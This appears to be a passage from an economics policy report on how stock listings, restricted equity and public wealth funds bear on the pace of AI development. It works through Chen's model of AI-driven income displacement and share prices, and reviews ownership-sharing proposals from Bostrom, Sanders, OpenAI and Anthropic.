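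Anthropic went public when its progress was unusually fast. If it later slowed towards its old rate, the listing would look like the cause even if the company had simply used up the easiest gains from AI assistance. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same way over the same months. If all three slowed together, the cause would probably be technical. If Anthropic alone sped up after November 2026, that would strengthen the case that the stock market hurries developers.

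If Anthropic started launching models in the last weeks of a quarter more often than it did while private, that would suggest pressure to meet forecasts. OpenAI would be a useful comparison until it goes public. Release dates wouldn't show how fast Anthropic trains its models, though.

The best evidence of restraint would be a delay that cost a developer a lot of money. For example, Anthropic might hold back a finished model for several months to keep testing it, even as rivals released theirs and Anthropic missed its revenue forecast. A two-week pause after an embarrassing incident, like OpenAI's in August, would be much weaker evidence.

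Outsiders will also need to know whether a developer slowed its training or just its releases. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of its report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised the company would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. If Anthropic keeps publishing such figures while it is a listed company, including ones that investors would dislike, outsiders could use them to check its promise to pace training.

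## Owners of private AI shares and everyone else

A rapid advance in AI could make people outside the AI companies poorer even if nothing goes wrong with the technology. If AI does much of the work that people now earn wages for, income will move from workers to the companies' owners. This gives workers a financial reason to want slower development. In a poll reported in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

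Workers could protect themselves by owning part of the companies whose AI might replace them, since the shares would gain value as the workers' wages fell. But founders, employees and early investors hold most of the shares in the younger developers, and ordinary savers cannot buy them. Economists call markets incomplete when people can't buy an asset that would insure them against a risk they face. Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas pointed out in 2012 that some of the missing shares are in companies that nobody has founded yet.

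### What people pay for partial insurance

In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, studies how this gap affects share prices. The paper describes an economy in which one household represents ordinary investors and a separate group of AI owners holds the restricted equity, meaning founder stakes, pre-IPO shares and other claims that the household cannot buy.

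Each year there is a small chance, p, that AI suddenly improves, which Chen calls a singularity. Total consumption then jumps by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, a loss called displacement. If the household consumed 70 out of 100 before, it now consumes 52.5 out of 150, a fall of 25%. The AI owners' consumption rises from 30 to 97.5.

The household can still buy listed shares. Listed AI companies pay 15 of the 100 in total dividends before the event and 48 of the 150 afterwards, or 3.2 times as much. Other companies' dividends rise from 85 to 102, or only 1.2 times as much. Listed AI shares therefore pay most when the household is poorest, so it will pay extra for them today.

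Chen uses a standard formula for how much extra. If the household's consumption changes by a factor of x, an additional dollar becomes worth x^(−γ) times as much to it, where γ measures how strongly it dislikes risk. With γ at 4 and x at 0.75, a dollar after the event is worth 3.16 times as much as a dollar now. The price of a share, as a multiple of its yearly dividend, is then:

**P/D = A / (1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p × x^(−γ) × G]**

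Here β, set at 0.96, is the value of next year's consumption relative to this year's, g is ordinary growth of 2% a year, and G is the factor by which the event multiplies the share's dividend. The first term in the square brackets covers an ordinary year and the second covers the event.

When p is 1%, the term in square brackets for shares in other companies is 0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2, or 1.028. Multiplying it by β(1 + g)^(1−γ), which is 0.905, gives an A of about 0.930, so these shares trade at 13.3 times their dividends.

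The formula gives AI shares a price of about 76 times dividends, which is too high. It assumes that every later event would also multiply AI dividends by 3.2, but AI companies already pay 32% of all dividends after the first event, and their share can't exceed 100%. A second event would multiply their dividends by only about 2.1. Chen calculates these steps one by one and gets a price of 26.5 times dividends, twice the figure for other shares.

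If there were no chance of the event, both kinds of share would trade at 9.5 times dividends. If the event could happen but the household kept its full share of consumption, AI shares would trade at 9.1 times dividends and others at 8.8. Almost the whole gap between 26.5 for AI shares and 13.3 for others therefore comes from displacement that the household can't insure against. The gap is smaller if the event might kill everyone, because all shares would then be worthless. With a 20% chance of extinction in each event, the multiples are 20.5 and 12.0.

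Real AI shares may be expensive for simpler reasons, such as investors expecting very large profits. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but concedes that faster-growing earnings explain part of this and that the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies. The model offers one possible reason for high prices, but nobody has measured how much of the price it explains.

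If the effect is real, workers' fears help developers raise money for faster AI development. A developer that can sell shares at 26.5 times dividends instead of 9.1 gives up about a third as much of the company to raise the same amount. The companies Chen considers don't sell new shares, so applying the result to fundraising is an inference. Easier fundraising would lower c, the cost of funding trouble during a delay in the extended hurdle formula, but it would also let developers buy more computing power.

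### Blocking AI that would raise total income

In an extension of the model, the event can also go well for the household, doubling its share up to a limit of 100%. Chen gives this outcome a 70% chance and the bad one 30%. The extension also lets the household block AI development altogether, which costs it a fraction of its consumption every year. Chen calls this cost kappa, but this report uses b because k already stands for the contest sensitivity.

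| | Household | AI owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Good outcome (70% chance) | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Bad outcome (30% chance) | 52.5 | 97.5 | 150 |
| Either outcome, if the household could buy restricted equity | 105 | 45 | 150 |

Total consumption rises by half in both outcomes, and the household's consumption rises on average from 70 to about 121. Yet the household pays to block AI in Chen's example, where the event has a 1% yearly chance and b is 1%.

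The household blocks because it is very risk-averse, with γ at 10. Its welfare depends on consumption raised to the power of 1 − γ, so a permanent fall to three-quarters of its old consumption makes its life 13.3 times as bad on the model's scale. The good outcome can at most reduce that badness from 1 to 0. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives 0.3 × 13.3 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 4, compared with 1 if nothing changes. A household that could buy restricted equity would consume 105 in either case, so it would have no reason to block.

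The example is sensitive to the cost of blocking and the household's attitude to risk. The highest cost the household would accept is a b of about 1.2%, so blocking stops being worthwhile if it costs slightly more than Chen assumes. At γ = 4, the value used to calculate the share prices above, the household would let AI go ahead even if blocking were free. The expensive AI shares and the public veto therefore come from households with quite different attitudes to risk.

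AI agents using Claude wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen says in the preface that the general blocking result is incorrect as written. It holds only if the extension excludes extinction. The model's main version sets consumption after extinction at zero, which is infinitely bad under Chen's formula, so even a fully insured household would block AI. The extension instead gives extinction a value of zero. Because every living household has a negative value under the same formula, extinction would count as the best possible result. Removing extinction from the numerical example does not change its conclusion.

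Insurance would also raise the amount of safety a delay must add before the household wants it. As for an investor with shares in every company, this hurdle is the monthly discount rate times the gain from AI, divided by everything a catastrophe would destroy. Without insurance, a household certain of the bad outcome loses 17.5 and has 52.5 left, so its hurdle is about −0.08% a month, and it would welcome a delay even if that made AI slightly less safe. With insurance, the household gains 35 and has 105 at risk, so its hurdle is about +0.08%. That is still far below the 8.3% at which Gan's developers race, because insurance against lost income does not reduce the danger of catastrophe.

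### A reason for insiders to share

The table shows a conflict for owners of restricted equity. If they keep the shares to themselves, they keep the gains but leave outsiders with a reason to stop the technology. Owners who want faster AI development may therefore do better by spreading ownership. This is also an inference, because the owners in Chen's paper do not choose whether to list their companies or sell their shares.

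Suppose insiders own all of a developer that is worth $1 trillion if it can carry on and $200 billion if the government stops it. If the chance of it being stopped is 30%, their shares are worth $760 billion on average. Giving 5% of the company to the public would leave them no worse off if it cut that chance to 25%.

A single developer might still refuse. If opposition depends on what the whole industry does, and three similar developers each have the same effect on it, one developer's gift would cut the chance only to about 28.3%. That developer would lose about $25 billion on average, while its rivals would benefit from a friendlier public without giving anything. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Sam Altman has suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US public fund. His proposal may cover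 more than OpenAI because each developer would rather the others gave too.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), Kalash, a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, suggests that a small public stake could serve AI companies as political insurance and cost them less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up. Kalash also warns that a government that owns part of a developer may be less willing to investigate it or to hold it liable for harm.

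Nobody has shown that owning shares makes people more tolerant of fast AI development, and many people object to it for reasons that a dividend wouldn't address. The National reports that about 73% of American voters oppose data centres in their own communities, where building them can push up energy costs. If sharing ownership with the public did work, it would mainly weaken opposition to fast development. People who want a slower pace for safety's sake might then see a public stake as payment for dropping their objections.

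### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes wide ownership, partly for political reasons. People and governments around the world could buy shares in the one or more companies developing artificial general intelligence. The host country's government would regulate these companies and could stop a dangerous project, but would promise not to seize the companies or tax them at confiscatory rates. Bostrom regards the present system as a rough version of this and does not claim great confidence in the proposal.

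Wide ownership would protect the companies from nationalisation, because powerful shareholders would oppose it. It might also reduce racing between countries, because a rival government that owned part of the leading developer would share in its success. In one version, the government and citizens of each foreign country could together own up to perhaps 20%. In terms of the hurdle, such a government would put some weight w on the leader's value when it set the pace of its own developers. Bostrom admits that shared ownership is not enough to make America's rivals give up their projects today, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

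Shareholders' voting power would not have to be proportional to their share of the profits. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone in the world could buy shares with one vote, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, or to founders. An ordinary buyer would get insurance but very little influence over the pace of development.

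Bostrom argues that letting investors worldwide own shares in AI developers would be fairer than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one person owns everything. Share ownership worldwide has a Gini of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AI and gave every American an equal stake, the Gini would be 0.96, because almost 96% of the world's people would have nothing. But the first figure covers shares in general, and ownership of an AI developer is probably much more concentrated, since seven people own about 9% of Anthropic.

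One reader on the forum LessWrong had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, to avoid adding to the risk of catastrophe. This reader objected that the proposal would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who had increased that risk. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively taking money that people had invested under the existing rules, but that governments could still add higher tax rates for extreme gains, as long as the rates did not approach 100%. Another reader argued that the profit motive pushes people inside companies to act against the public interest, as it did in the tobacco industry. Bostrom answered that officials and the heads of charities also misuse their positions, and that regulators could still forbid harmful business.

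A third reader wanted the law to require AI developers to list on a stock exchange, since private individuals can hardly buy shares in unlisted ones. This would fill part of the gap in Chen's model, but it could also speed up development, because selling new shares raises money for the developer. Another reader suggested that governments should buy only existing shares on the stock exchange, which gives the company no extra cash. Almost all the shares in Anthropic's listing were new. Existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million of the 1,127 million shares in the offering, and about $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion raised went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). People who bought those shares to protect themselves against AI therefore also helped fund its development.

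### Public funds and a levy on AI companies

A public wealth fund would own shares on behalf of citizens, including those with no savings. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026. Anthropic announced its own version in October but kept it inside the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to shareholder approval, and allows the board to add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If each rise is measured from the last, a tenfold increase in value could bring the fund to 15%.

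That design resembles Chen's recommendation to arrange transfers in advance that grow if AI makes its owners much richer. But the extra shares are at the board's discretion, and no citizen has a claim on the fund. Anthropic says only that it might donate large sums to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, called it "more of an intention to do things in the future", according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Elon Musk responded by pledging to give every American child one SpaceX share, worth about $146 at the time.

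Chen's model gives a rough idea of how large a transfer would need to be. The calculations below apply a tax on AI owners' consumption after the bad outcome, starting from the same total of 150. As in Chen's model, the share wasted grows with the size of the transfer, so a 20% tax loses 10% of what it raises and a 50% tax loses 25%.

| Tax on AI owners | Amount reaching the household | Household's consumption (70 before the event) |
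|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.5 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 57.3 |
| 20% | 17.6 | 70.1 |
| 50% | 36.6 | 89.1 |

A 5% share offsets about a quarter of the household's loss, and a 20% share offsets all of it. A 5% stake in only a few developers would offset less, because it would miss the income of every other AI owner. Transfers work much better if AI makes the economy vastly larger. In Chen's extreme case, consumption grows tenfold while the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves. A 30% tax would leave the household with 3.5 times what it had before, even if more than a quarter of the money were wasted.

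Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan in June 2026. His bill would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to make a one-time transfer of 50% of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would initially pay each American about $1,000 a year and support public services. Sanders estimates that it would be worth almost $7 trillion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026).

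Bernie Sanders's proposed fund could not sell its shares, so it would have to make its payments from dividends. Paying out 5% of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year. Since the public would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends, but the leading AI developers are still losing money. Sanders acknowledged the problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) adds that the tax would probably lower the share prices behind the $7 trillion figure, and that it would also apply to companies such as Tesla, Nvidia and Dell.

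Unlike the companies' plans, the bill would give the public votes as well as money. The president would nominate and the Senate would confirm seven commissioners, who would use the shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. Like any investor with equal stakes in every American developer, the commissioners would want a slower race among those developers, though perhaps not against Chinese companies. But because the public's payments would depend on AI profits, voters might press the commissioners to speed up development.

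Kalash instead wants a small non-voting stake, held in a fund kept separate from the regulators. This would make political control of AI models less likely but leave the present owners to set the pace of development. According to Roll Call, the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, although Donald Trump has also spoken favourably of the public owning part of AI companies.

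### How much insurance a listing provides

Anthropic's listing gave the public its first chance to buy shares in a large company that does little besides AI, but only a small part of the company was sold. The day after the listing, its market value was about $1.6 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive, according to The Korea Times. The 1,127 million shares in the offering were about 6% of all shares counted this way. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* reports that insiders other than the founders could sell roughly another 315 million from the first day, which would bring the total to about 8%.

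Small investors received about 15% of the shares in Anthropic's public offering, worth some $14 billion, after asking for $115 billion to $120 billion, according to Hughes in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX*. Their shares make up less than 1% of the company. More than 360,000 people asked for shares through the trading app Robinhood, and each received at least one. Anthropic also sold 313 million shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies, almost twice as many as small investors received in total.

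Many people will own Anthropic shares through index funds without choosing to. These funds usually buy each company in proportion to the value of its tradeable shares. The analytics firm Intropic estimates that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of 2026. This must mean 30% of the tradeable shares, or about 2% of the company, because so few shares are on the market.

This gives a typical saver very little protection. Suppose Anthropic's tradeable shares are worth $100 billion in a stock market worth $60 trillion. A saver with $60,000 in a fund that tracks the whole market would own $100 of Anthropic. If the shares rose tenfold, the saver would gain $900.

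The same saver owns much more of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, publicly traded companies that hold stakes in AI developers or sell to them. Bostrom also mentions SoftBank as an indirect way to invest in OpenAI. These are imperfect substitutes because AI could damage the companies' other businesses.

A share in one developer can also fail to protect a worker who loses their job to AI. Chen's household buys shares in the whole listed AI industry, but a worker who buys only Anthropic shares loses out if another company's model replaces them. Competition between developers could pass most of AI's gains on to customers through lower prices, leaving little for any shareholder.

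Even perfect AI shares would help only people with savings. At Chen's prices, $100 of AI shares pays about $3.80 a year in dividends, which the event would raise to about $12. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and expects to lose a quarter of it would need roughly $180,000 of AI shares, or three years' pay, to make up the loss. Bostrom notes that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares that American households hold in listed companies. The people with the most to fear from losing their wages mostly own few or no shares, and they can't sell a claim on their future earnings to buy some.

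Listing OpenAI and every other private developer on the stock market would therefore leave most of this risk uninsured. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would need long-term income support. He suggested paying for it with taxes on the companies concerned or a higher capital gains tax. People could benefit from this support without owning shares.
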